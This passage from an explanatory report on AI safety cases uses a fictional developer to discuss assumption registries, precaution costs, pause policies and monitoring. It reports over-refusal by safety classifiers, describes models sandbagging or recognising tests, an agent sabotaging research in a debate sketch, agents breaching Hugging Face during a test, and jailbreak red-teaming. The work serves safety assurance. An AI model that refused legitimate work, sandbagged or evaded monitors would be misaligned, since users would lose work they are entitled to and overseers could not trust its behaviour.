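| High ability in attack, low ability in monitoring | 300 | 50% | 150 |

If Northgate assumed high ability throughout, it would expect 30 successful attacks and might think it had considered the worst case. The mixed assumption gives five times as many. The same model can be strong at attacking and weak at monitoring because these are different tasks. A model that writes working attack code may still be poor at spotting an attack split across several conversations. It might also be less likely to report an attack it does spot if the attacker is a copy of itself.

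The mixed case is too pessimistic if the two abilities rise and fall together. Northgate could check this by testing the model in both roles. Until then, it should use the assumption less favourable to each claim. The problem will probably become more common, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

The same difficulty arises with time. If Northgate assumes that a dangerous model will arrive early, it is being cautious, because it will strengthen its safeguards sooner. But if it also assumes that tools for checking models will arrive early, because better models will help build them, it is using fast progress to argue for less caution.

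### What caution costs, and what it hides

Precautions have drawbacks, some of which affect users. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a research version of its classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic (3,800 per million requests) and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. OpenAI's newer monitoring of training and internal use adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. Meeting OpenAI's stricter security standards has also delayed frontier research.

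In cyber security, refusals can also increase risk. Defenders and attackers make much the same requests to find flaws in a program, and a defender who is refused may leave the flaw in place. Northgate should include that loss in c. Developers have partly addressed this problem by giving trusted users wider access, and Anthropic exempts some of them from its classifiers. This reduces the loss to defenders but makes the safety case depend on how well the company vets trusted users. Anthropic also found that it could apply its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, though it doubts that this will hold at higher levels.

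Conservative rules also make ratings less informative. If a developer rates every new model "High" because it can't rule High out, outsiders can't tell a model that barely raised suspicion from one that is clearly dangerous. Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says its uncertainty about whether its models had passed the thresholds left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

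The remedy is to publish the state of the evidence along with the decision. Northgate could use two labels, "reached" and "not ruled out", and apply the same safeguards to both. OpenAI did something like this with Astra by announcing the suspicion in August and the designation in September. Governments would learn more from the labels if Northgate also gave its probability and stated what evidence would change it. People could then check over several years how often "not ruled out" later became "reached".

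### The exception for competitors

A precaution is worth less if the people it is meant to stop can use another company's model. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and nine out of ten attackers Northgate turns away switch to it. The share of the loss that Northgate's safeguards remove falls from 80% to 8%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.125% to 1.25%. The reviewer's 7% would still justify the safeguards. This argument about switching is weaker for accidents inside Northgate, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make Northgate's own agents less likely to break out of a test.

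In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that the company first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. Announcing the change is the most useful condition, because outsiders could not otherwise examine the company's reasons.

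An exception like this can spread, because one developer can cite the least careful developer as a reason to relax its own safeguards, and the next can then cite both. A company under commercial pressure is also poorly placed to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, since it usually can't inspect them.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic went further and removed its general commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0 (February 2026) has no such requirement. GovAI notes that the earlier promise had never been unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme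 emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any rival that reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen. It also thinks some safeguards in its earlier policy may be impossible without government help. GovAI adds that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any strict rule that a company applies to itself has this serious flaw, since people who dislike the consequence may start to see the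 evidence differently.

Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a top research team.

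Neither commitment covers the situation most people worry about, a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. Both also reverse the usual direction of caution, because they bind Anthropic only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. When it can't tell what they are doing, it is free to continue. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other cases, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders could not show that it had broken such a statement of intent.

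The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing in the policy works as a gate before release. He argues that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument but also decides what counts as one, and that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer prepare for a pause and might then find one impractical when it needs it. The policy does have some internal checks. GovAI notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that of its competitors.

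On the separate issue of trust, thezvi argues that withdrawing the old commitments broke a promise because people had relied on them when making important decisions, though he credits Anthropic with admitting it openly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Both can be right, since Anthropic had published the exceptions, but GovAI found that it also let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

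GovAI came to view the change more favourably after studying it more closely. It had thought a pause unlikely even under the old rule, and it prefers an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. It still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. This judgement seems fair. The old commitment was less useful than it looked, but removing it leaves outsiders without a clear point at which they could say that Anthropic should have stopped.

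Anthropic did slow down nine months later, in November 2026. It postponed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but distinguishes that from slowing down enough to build it safely.

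These delays are evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. Such a rule would, however, make its decisions easier for outsiders to predict. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay in training, so an outsider could not have predicted it from the published policy and can't use it to predict the next delay.

### Proof of safety at shared limits

On the same day, 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it did under Anthropic's old "affirmative case", but the rule would apply to every developer. OpenAI cites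 its own pause in September, which it says hurt it competitively, as a reason for common standards.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour, because this has become harder as models have improved. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he asked developers to commit to limits they would not cross until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. In his essay, Amodei similarly calls for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

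OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If p is the probability the model assigned to each piece that came next, perplexity is e raised to minus the average of ln p. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Developers can compute perplexity during training, before anyone has built tools around the model, so a limit based on it could take effect early.

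Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger. In a list that Mint's *Explained* quotes, Pachocki concedes that developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a model could stay within the limit and still become much more dangerous. Perplexity also cannot fall below some unknown floor. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, and a fixed margin would cover less each time. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which helps only if any one of them can trigger the limit on its own.

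The Greek news site Infocom points out that the proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time to encourage a shared measure, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

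## Registries of assumptions and dependencies

Northgate's release decision depends on several unproven assumptions. Its action level of 9.4 hours is based on the assumptions that time horizons double every four months and that attackers can get 1.5 times as much out of a model as its testers did. Its bound on safeguard failures is based on an assumption about how similar attacks are to each other. If these assumptions appear only in separate calculations, someone who finds that one is wrong may not know which claims it undermines. A registry lists them together and links each to the claims that depend on it.

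An assumption registry belongs to a single safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "registry" differently, for a proposed "AI Safety Case Registry" where agencies could store and compare complete, verified safety cases.

### Finding the assumptions

Assumptions can be found by taking one step of the argument, accepting its evidence as accurate, and asking how its conclusion could still be false. Each answer is a candidate for the registry. Northgate argues that its model is below the cyber threshold (G2) because it scored low on hacking tasks. Even if the scores are accurate, the model could be above the threshold for several reasons.

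| Why the step might fail | What Northgate writes down |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better prompts and tools than the testers had | An assumption about the elicitation gap |
| The tasks don't resemble real attacks | An assumption about the tasks |
| The model recognised the test and held back | An assumption about sandbagging |
| The firm hosting the test environment changed it without notice | A dependency on that firm |
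| Northgate tested an older version than the one it is releasing | Neither, because it can check the version and cite the record as evidence |

The same question applies to the step from G2, G3 and G4 to the main claim, G1. Northgate's threshold describes what the model can do for one small organisation. A model below that threshold might still cause unacceptable harm if thousands of attackers each gained a little, so Northgate is also assuming that these small gains don't add up to unacceptable harm.

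A thorough search produces more assumptions than anyone could keep track of. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 guidance on uncertainty in estimates of reactor risk, concentrates on "key" assumptions, those that could change the decision at hand. To test an assumption, engineers replace it with a reasonable alternative, one with at least as sound a technical basis, and recalculate the risk. Suppose a change to a plant is acceptable if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. If the original assumption gives an increase of 0.4 in a million and the alternative gives 3 in a million, the assumption is key. If the alternative gives 0.6 in a million, the assumption is not key, and engineers still document it but don't have to settle which version is right.

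Northgate can apply this test to its action level. Its model's horizon is below 6 hours, with 95% confidence. If horizons double every 89 days instead of every four months, the action level falls from 9.4 to 6.4 hours. If strengthening the safeguards takes two months, that change alone lowers it to 6.7 hours. Neither change by itself affects the decision, but together they lower the action level to 4.0 hours and Northgate has to act. Engineers also vary related assumptions together because testing them one at a time can miss combined effects like this.

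### What published AI cases take for granted

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues later used for their confidence calculations. The template divides the main claim into smaller ones, and a side-claim at each division states that the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. It calls for evidence for most of these side-claims but leaves three as unsupported assumptions.

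The first is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all cyberattacks. This is true by definition, because the template counts any attack that isn't conventional as novel. The second is that only the choice of test tasks and the pass marks determine whether the tests are adequate. The third is that a test can underestimate a model only if the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed.

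Only the first of these is safe to leave without evidence. If someone invents a much better way of prompting models six months after a release, the original score will have been too low, even if the testers used every method known at the time and the model performed as well as it could. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending conservative thresholds. A registry entry would show that the size of the margin depends on this assumption.

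The template also assumes that models gain simpler dangerous abilities before harder ones. Developers therefore test at least the scenarios that need the least skill, because a model that fails those would be unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumption is less reliable for language models than for people, because models can fail at simple tasks and succeed at harder ones. Northgate should record the assumption and test a few harder scenarios as a check.

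Newer evidence has weakened another of the template's assumptions. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered frontier models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. METR has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its test environment. This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't underperform on a test deliberately, though it doesn't prove that a model would. If an assumption is undated, later readers have no warning that the evidence has changed since it was made.

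*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer whose red team tries to get past the safeguards. For each member, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled from a list. It adjusts these curves for other defences, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend. This method assumes that the listed requests represent what attackers want, that the red team is as skilled and patient as the attackers, and that the trend continues. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because an attacker who finds one prompt that defeats every refusal could get all the remaining requests fulfilled at once.

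### Assumptions in alignment cases

Some published safety cases are meant to show that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's research. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one copy of the model argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a simulated human judge decides which copy earns a reward. If honest answers earn the most reward, training should make the agent mostly honest.

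The sketch names its main assumptions near the start and is frank about how little supports some of them.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Support |
|---|---|---|
| During training, the models didn't avoid strategies that would have earned high rewards | Training may have stopped before the models learned honest play | Six early ideas, but no reliable method |
| A debater can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too costly to find | Dishonest answers can win | A new debate method, which would need a proof |
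| Human judges make no large systematic errors | Training rewards wrong answers | Trial debates, including some with known answers |
| Small changes in the inputs don't change the result | The system gives no answer to the affected questions | None yet |
| A few wrong answers can't cause great harm | A low error rate is no longer enough | An offline data centre that the developer regularly resets |

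A registry should record what would happen if each assumption were false, because the effects differ. If the fourth assumption were false, the proposed debate method would produce a less useful system, but not necessarily a less safe one. The agent could learn to give persuasive wrong answers if the third were false. Both assumptions are uncertain, but a developer with limited time should investigate the third first.

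Buhl and colleagues left the evidence boxes in the debate sketch's diagram blank where they had no evidence. One blank box belongs to the claim that avoiding rewarded strategies is the main way training could fail, which they describe as "mostly a hunch". Leaving a box blank is better than filling it with a weak citation, because readers can see where the next research should go.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* presents five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models then available showed a worrying level of either ability.

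This argument assumes that successful scheming requires both abilities, that the tests are easier than scheming in practice, and that the models tried to pass. The third assumption is hard to verify, because a model with these abilities might be able to hide them. The tests are more convincing if the developer runs them on every generation of models, since weaker models would probably show some of the ability before a successor could conceal all of it. A registry entry for this assumption should therefore cite the results of earlier models as well as the latest one.

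### How older industries keep track

Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since developed their own ways of handling assumptions, mostly because the people who make an assumption are rarely the ones who discover that it is false.

ARP4754, the aerospace industry's guidelines for developing civil aircraft, tells engineers to state their assumptions, pass them on to the people affected and support them with data. If a false assumption could seriously reduce safety, engineers can also show that the aircraft's design limits the damage. Northgate might not be able to prove its assumption that most attackers are unskilled, but it could likewise reduce the harm from a skilled attacker by limiting how many tasks a new account can run.

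EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, requires a supplier's safety case to list the conditions under which its product is safe, such as a maintenance interval. An engineer who builds the product into a larger system must show that the system meets each condition or add the condition to that system's own list, which passes it to the next company. AI developers could use the same method when other firms build on their models. If Northgate's argument depends on customers logging what the model does with hacking tools, each customer's safety case should show that the customer keeps these logs or pass the requirement on.

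Carmakers have a similar problem with parts that suppliers design before knowing which car will use them. Under ISO 26262, the supplier records its assumptions about how the car will use the part. The carmaker then checks these assumptions against the actual design and has to resolve any mismatch. A general-purpose AI model resembles such a part because its developer knows little about the products that will use it.

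A model supplied by another company, like Northgate's outside classifier, can change after the customer has checked it, whereas a carmaker doesn't usually expect a supplier to suddenly replace a brake controller it has approved. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on another company's model.

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions whose failure would force them to change the plan, and then ask which of these could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose a "signpost" that would indicate that it is failing, take "shaping" actions to keep it true, and prepare "hedging" actions in case it fails.

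Northgate's monitor relies on an outside firm's classifier, so its signpost could be a change in the classifier's version number. To shape events, Northgate could negotiate a contract that requires 30 days' notice of any update. As a hedge, it could keep a second classifier ready. Without the hedge, Northgate would learn from an accurate warning that its monitoring had become unreliable, but would have no replacement.

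A registry can also begin before most of the evidence exists. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished assurance case for a digital copy of UK airspace, used to train and test AI air traffic controllers. It lists assumptions separately from claims and evidence so that outsiders can judge the assumptions and suggest ways to close gaps. The paper doesn't yet claim that the digital copy is accurate enough, but it sets out the evidence still needed.

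### Default assumptions

A default assumption applies whenever specific evidence is lacking. American regulators have used defaults for decades to assess chemicals, because they often have data on rats and none on people. Under a common default, they divide the highest dose that didn't harm the animals by 10, in case people are more sensitive, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest harmless dose for rats was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the daily limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

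A default also needs stated grounds for departing from it. In 1994, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain its defaults and say what evidence would justify setting one aside. The EPA had already done this for kidney tumours in male rats. It normally assumes that a chemical that causes tumours in animals may also cause them in people, but some chemicals cause these kidney tumours by acting on a protein that male rats make in large amounts and people don't.

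In 1991, the EPA listed the three findings it required before accepting this explanation for a chemical. The rats' kidney cells had to contain more and larger droplets than usual, the droplets had to contain that protein, and the kidneys had to show other damage typical of the process. If a chemical met all three conditions and had no other way of causing the tumours, the EPA would not count the tumours as evidence of a danger to people. Manufacturers therefore knew what they had to prove, and it wasn't enough to argue that the default was too cautious.

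The EPA later weakened the role of defaults. Its 2005 cancer guidelines begin with an analysis of all available data and use a default only if needed. This makes better use of good data but leaves more room for argument about whether the data are good enough. In 2009, the National Research Council recommended that the EPA depart from a default only if the alternative was clearly superior. It also warned about unstated defaults, such as treating an unstudied chemical as if it posed no risk. AI developers can easily treat a danger they have no test for in the same way.

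The lower-bound rule and the "cannot rule out" rule that OpenAI has used are also defaults, but its governance framework doesn't specify how strong a test result must be to rule a threshold out. Outsiders can see which conclusion the company will favor under uncertainty, but not what evidence would change that conclusion.

Northgate could treat its four-month doubling time as a default and state what would justify departing from it. The company might switch to a faster rate as soon as one new model exceeded the trend, but to a slower rate only after three models in a row fell below it. The condition for a slower rate is deliberately stricter because adopting one by mistake would shrink the safety margin.

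### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone tests it properly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Partly for this reason, Boeing rated the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

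Boeing did use a simulator to test how pilots would respond. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly in these tests, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause this in flight. A failed sensor would also set off several warnings, so the pilots in the simulator faced a much clearer problem than an airline crew would.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two aircraft. Both crews faced multiple warnings and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but a congressional investigation later found that in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

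A registry entry reading "pilots will respond within four seconds; evidence: simulator tests" would have looked complete. It would have revealed the weakness only if it had also described the test conditions and included the slow response from 2012. Northgate could make a similar mistake if it assumed that staff could close access to the model within an hour and tested this with a drill announced in advance. A real attack might begin at night, with several systems sending alerts at once.

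### The fields of an entry

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a register for AI, although it lists privacy claims rather than safety assumptions. Each entry states what is protected, from whom, through which channel, what may be disclosed, what guarantee applies and what evidence supports it. A reviewer checks that every asset has a claim and that no field is missing. If the answer in a field is "none", the register records this as a residual risk.

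An assumption registry needs different fields but can follow the same rule about gaps. AI has no agreed format for these registries, so the fields below are a proposal that combines practices from several industries.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Statement | One assumption or dependency, worded so that someone could show it to be false |
| Claims supported | Every claim that would lose support if the statement were false |
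| Evidence | The tests or reasoning behind it, their conditions and any contrary results |
| Confidence | How likely the statement is to be true |
| Effect if false | What would change in the argument or the release decision |
| Owner | One person who must keep the entry accurate and act on it |
| Indicator | An observation that would suggest the statement is false |
| Review date | When the owner must next look at it, even if nothing has happened |
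| History | Earlier versions, with the date and reason for each change |

The illustration below fills in five entries for Northgate. "A" marks an assumption and "D" a dependency. High confidence means at least 95%, medium means 70% to 95%, and low means below 70%. All the evidence is invented.

| Entry | Statement | Claims | Evidence | Confidence | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Attackers can get at most 1.5 times the horizon that testers measured | G2 | A second team spent a month on better tools and got 1.3 times | Medium | At 3 times, the action level falls to 4.7 hours and Northgate must act |
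| A2 | Attacks resemble the 30 families used in testing | G3, G4 | Comparison with attacks published in the past year | Low | The bound on refusals lapses, and monitoring may miss the same attacks |
| A3 | By default, horizons double every four months | G2 | Trend across earlier models | Medium | At 89 days, the action level falls to 6.4 hours |
| A4 | The classifier flags at least 90% of misuse attempts | G4 | It flagged 465 of 500 planted attempts | Medium | More attacks that get past the refusals go unnoticed |
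| D1 | The supplier keeps version 4 of the classifier in service | G4 | A contract requiring 30 days' notice of changes | Medium | The evidence for A4 no longer applies |

| Entry | Owner | Indicator | Review date | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Head of evaluations | An outsider gets more than 1.5 times Northgate's result | 1 March | Raised the factor from 1.2 after the second team's test |
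| A2 | Head of red-teaming | An attack from a new family succeeds | 1 February | Added eight families to the original 22 |
| A3 | Forecasting lead | A new model exceeds the trend | 1 March | No changes |
| A4 | Monitoring lead | The classifier flags under 90% of planted attempts | 1 February | Repeated the test on version 4 |
| D1 | Supplier manager | The version number changes | 1 June | Supplier replaced version 3 |

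A2 deserves attention first because confidence in it is low and it affects two claims. Northgate could gather more evidence for it or make the argument depend on it less. The company should also resist the temptation to raise the confidence rating just before a release, which the history field makes easier to notice.

Northgate recorded the assumption about the classifier (A4) separately from the classifier itself (D1). If it had combined them in one entry, the supplier manager might have updated the version number and left the 465 flagged attempts as evidence for software nobody had tested.

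### When an assumption fails

In a large safety case, people need software to find everything that a failed assumption affects. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into a form that computers can search and reason about. In its example, which concerns attempts to manipulate language models, an engineer can search for the claims affected by a defeater called "Jailbreak", or for evidence more than 180 days old.

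Under one of their rules, if an assumption is not true, the software marks any claim made in its context as not true. Confirming an assumption doesn't make the claim true, which is sensible, but marking the claim as not true goes too far. If A1 is false because attackers can get twice the measured horizon, Northgate's model may still be below the threshold. The company would have lost its reason for believing G2, but it wouldn't have learned that G2 is false.

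Northgate's registry should therefore mark such a claim as "unsupported" until someone has reviewed it. This still prevents the company from relying on the claim, and it avoids reporting that a model is dangerous just because one argument for its safety has failed.

### One assumption behind several safeguards

Developers often use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each fail on 1% of attacks, all three fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attacks, or one in a million.

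Now suppose that all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 2% chance of being false, and that none of them works if it is. The overall chance of failure is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.02

The result is about 2%, or 20,000 times the original figure. Making each layer ten times more reliable would hardly change the 2%, and neither would adding a fourth layer that relied on the same assumption. Halving the chance that the assumption is false would halve it.

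A false assumption may weaken the layers without disabling them. The right-hand column of the next table shows the results if each layer then fails on 30% of attacks, still independently of the others.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Expected successes per million attacks if no layer then works | Expected successes if each layer then fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
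| 0.1% | 1,001 | 28 |
| 2% | 20,001 | 541 |
| 30% | 300,001 | 8,101 |

These figures are averages. With a 2% chance of complete failure, the most likely outcome is still about one successful attack in a million, so while the assumption held, Northgate could run the system for months without seeing any sign of the problem.

Suppose Northgate tuned three layers, the model's refusals, a filter on its answers and the monitor, on the same 30 families of attack. All three then rely on assumption A2, and Northgate's low confidence in A2 means it sees at least a 30% chance that A2 is false. The last row would then apply, unless the layers generalise well to new attacks. Northgate could test this by keeping some families out of the tuning data and checking whether the same attacks from those families get past all three layers.

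Physical systems have the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that duplicate components may share software, calibration or a power supply. A second sensor protects against the failure of the first, but if both use the same wrong calibration, they will give the same wrong reading.

The debate sketch also uses one assumption to support two claims. Buhl and colleagues assume that their research agent is not "extremely superhuman" when they dismiss the possibility that it manipulates its own training, and again when they argue that it can do only limited damage from inside its data centre. A much more capable agent could undermine both claims at once. The sketch states the assumption each time, but a registry entry listing both claims would make the connection easier to see.

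Safeguards can also fail in combination when every assumption about them is true. In an example from Kotevska and colleagues, a hospital helps several partners train a model. Its patient records never leave its computers, the central server can't read its contributions, and the finished model passes tests for leaks. A partner might still work out when the hospital took part by combining the public list of members, the timing of the training rounds and the model's answers. Each safeguard works, but none hides information about the hospital's participation. The problem is visible only because the register has a separate entry for participation. Northgate's reviewers should look for harms that none of G2, G3 and G4 covers, as well as errors within each.

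### The duty to record what would undo the argument

The EU Code requires something close to an assumption registry. In its report on each model, a signatory must justify why the risk is acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must also explain assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

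OpenAI makes nearly the same commitment about its own justifications. It adds that recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts inform the list of conditions, "as available and appropriate". That wording leaves the company free to decide when outside advice is necessary.

A condition that would undo an argument is usually the negation of one of its assumptions. Northgate's assumption A1 is that attackers can get at most 1.5 times the horizon its testers measured, so the corresponding condition is that somebody gets more. If Northgate keeps a registry, it can produce most of the required list of conditions by negating the entries. With only the list, it may not know which claims each condition affects or who should be watching for it.

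The Code does require some of the other information for the report as a whole. Reports need a version number, and updates need a changelog. Signatories must also assign responsibility for managing risks and monitor their models after release. But the Code doesn't require an owner, a confidence rating or an indicator for each condition. A developer could try to satisfy it with a condition such as "the model proves more capable than expected", which is foreseeable but far less useful than "an outside team gets a horizon above 9 hours" because it doesn't make clear when someone should act.

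The Code also lets signatories keep records of their key decisions and risk processes in different places and assemble them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, and the records may still be good. But a list of assumptions assembled only on request would lose much of its usefulness, because the company needs to know how its claims are connected as soon as an assumption fails.

When the Code appeared in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might influence expectations outside Europe. If so, the wording of this duty matters beyond the companies that have signed. The public may not see the results, however, because signatories need only publish a summary of each report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial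 information.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of conditions under which a safeguard fails is also useful to attackers. Northgate could publish A1 and A3 in full, since knowing its elicitation factor or doubling time would hardly help an attacker. For A2, it could publish the confidence rating and the affected claims, and give the names of the 30 attack families only to the regulator.

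## Known unknowns and risks nobody has listed

Northgate's registry lists what the company assumes to be true. The company also has questions it can't answer yet, such as whether an attacker could spread one hacking job over several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. A company that carries on as normal while it waits for an answer is in effect assuming a good one. Northgate gives each question an owner and an interim plan, and records which claims a bad answer would weaken.

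A long list of open questions shows that people have thought about the problem, but the list may still be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* points out that the test's designers did not anticipate the path that made the breach possible.

### Removing doubts one at a time

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by looking for reasons to reject it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed the underlying principle in *Eliminative Induction* as a basis for deciding how much confidence a safety argument deserves. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as the argument's author eliminates doubts. Assurance 2.0 also looks for reasons to reject a claim, called defeaters, but alongside a positive argument for it.

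BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, because people tend to notice evidence for whatever they are trying to prove.

Northgate could apply the method to G4, "monitoring catches what the safeguards miss". This wording is too vague to challenge, so the company would first restate it as "the monitor flags at least 90% of the misuse attempts that get past the refusals". The company's evidence is that the monitor flagged 465 of 500 planted attempts.

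The next step is to look for three kinds of defeaters, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim might be false. An undermining defeater is a reason the evidence might be unreliable. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from the evidence to the claim, so the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

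| Doubt about G4 | Kind | What Northgate found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor might not run at busy times | Rebutting | Logs show that it read every conversation for 90 days | Removed |
| A label on the test accounts might have given them away | Undermining | Without the label, it flagged 94 of 100 new attempts | Removed |
| The score might be luck | Undercutting | The 95% lower bound for 465 out of 500 is about 91% | Removed |
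| Planted attempts might be easier to spot than attempts that get past the refusals | Undercutting | It flagged only 34 of 40 attempts that had got past an earlier model's refusals | Confirmed |
| Attackers might split a job across accounts | Rebutting | No test yet | Open |
| There might be a way past the monitor that nobody has thought of | Rebutting | No test can rule this out | Open |

A reviewer can challenge the answers too. The logs might omit conversations that never reached the monitor, for example, so Northgate would have to compare the logs with a separate count from its servers.

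The monitor flagged 34 of the 40 attempts (85%) that had got past the earlier refusals, with a lower bound of about 73%. Because the doubt was confirmed, Northgate must improve the monitor or weaken the claim, perhaps to "at least 70%". The weaker claim allows three times as many attacks to go unflagged, so the company would have to check whether G1, its main claim, still holds.

Users of the method sometimes report the result as a count, which here would be three doubts removed out of six. This count isn't a probability. If a reviewer thinks of two more doubts, it becomes three out of eight, although the monitor hasn't changed. An author who searches less thoroughly will also get a better-looking count. Goodenough's method requires identifying all sources of doubt, but nobody can confirm that an author has done so.

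*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) deals with risks nobody has listed by treating the incompleteness of the case as a doubt in its own right. The last row of Northgate's table does the same. The row doesn't identify anything to test, but it stops the company from reporting that it has removed every doubt.

### When an open doubt is acceptable

Northgate can carry the doubt about split jobs forward as a residual doubt if it estimates the risk and the person responsible accepts that risk, but writing "open" in the table isn't enough. Northgate might limit how many hacking tasks a new account can run, schedule a test for next month and record what would reopen the decision.

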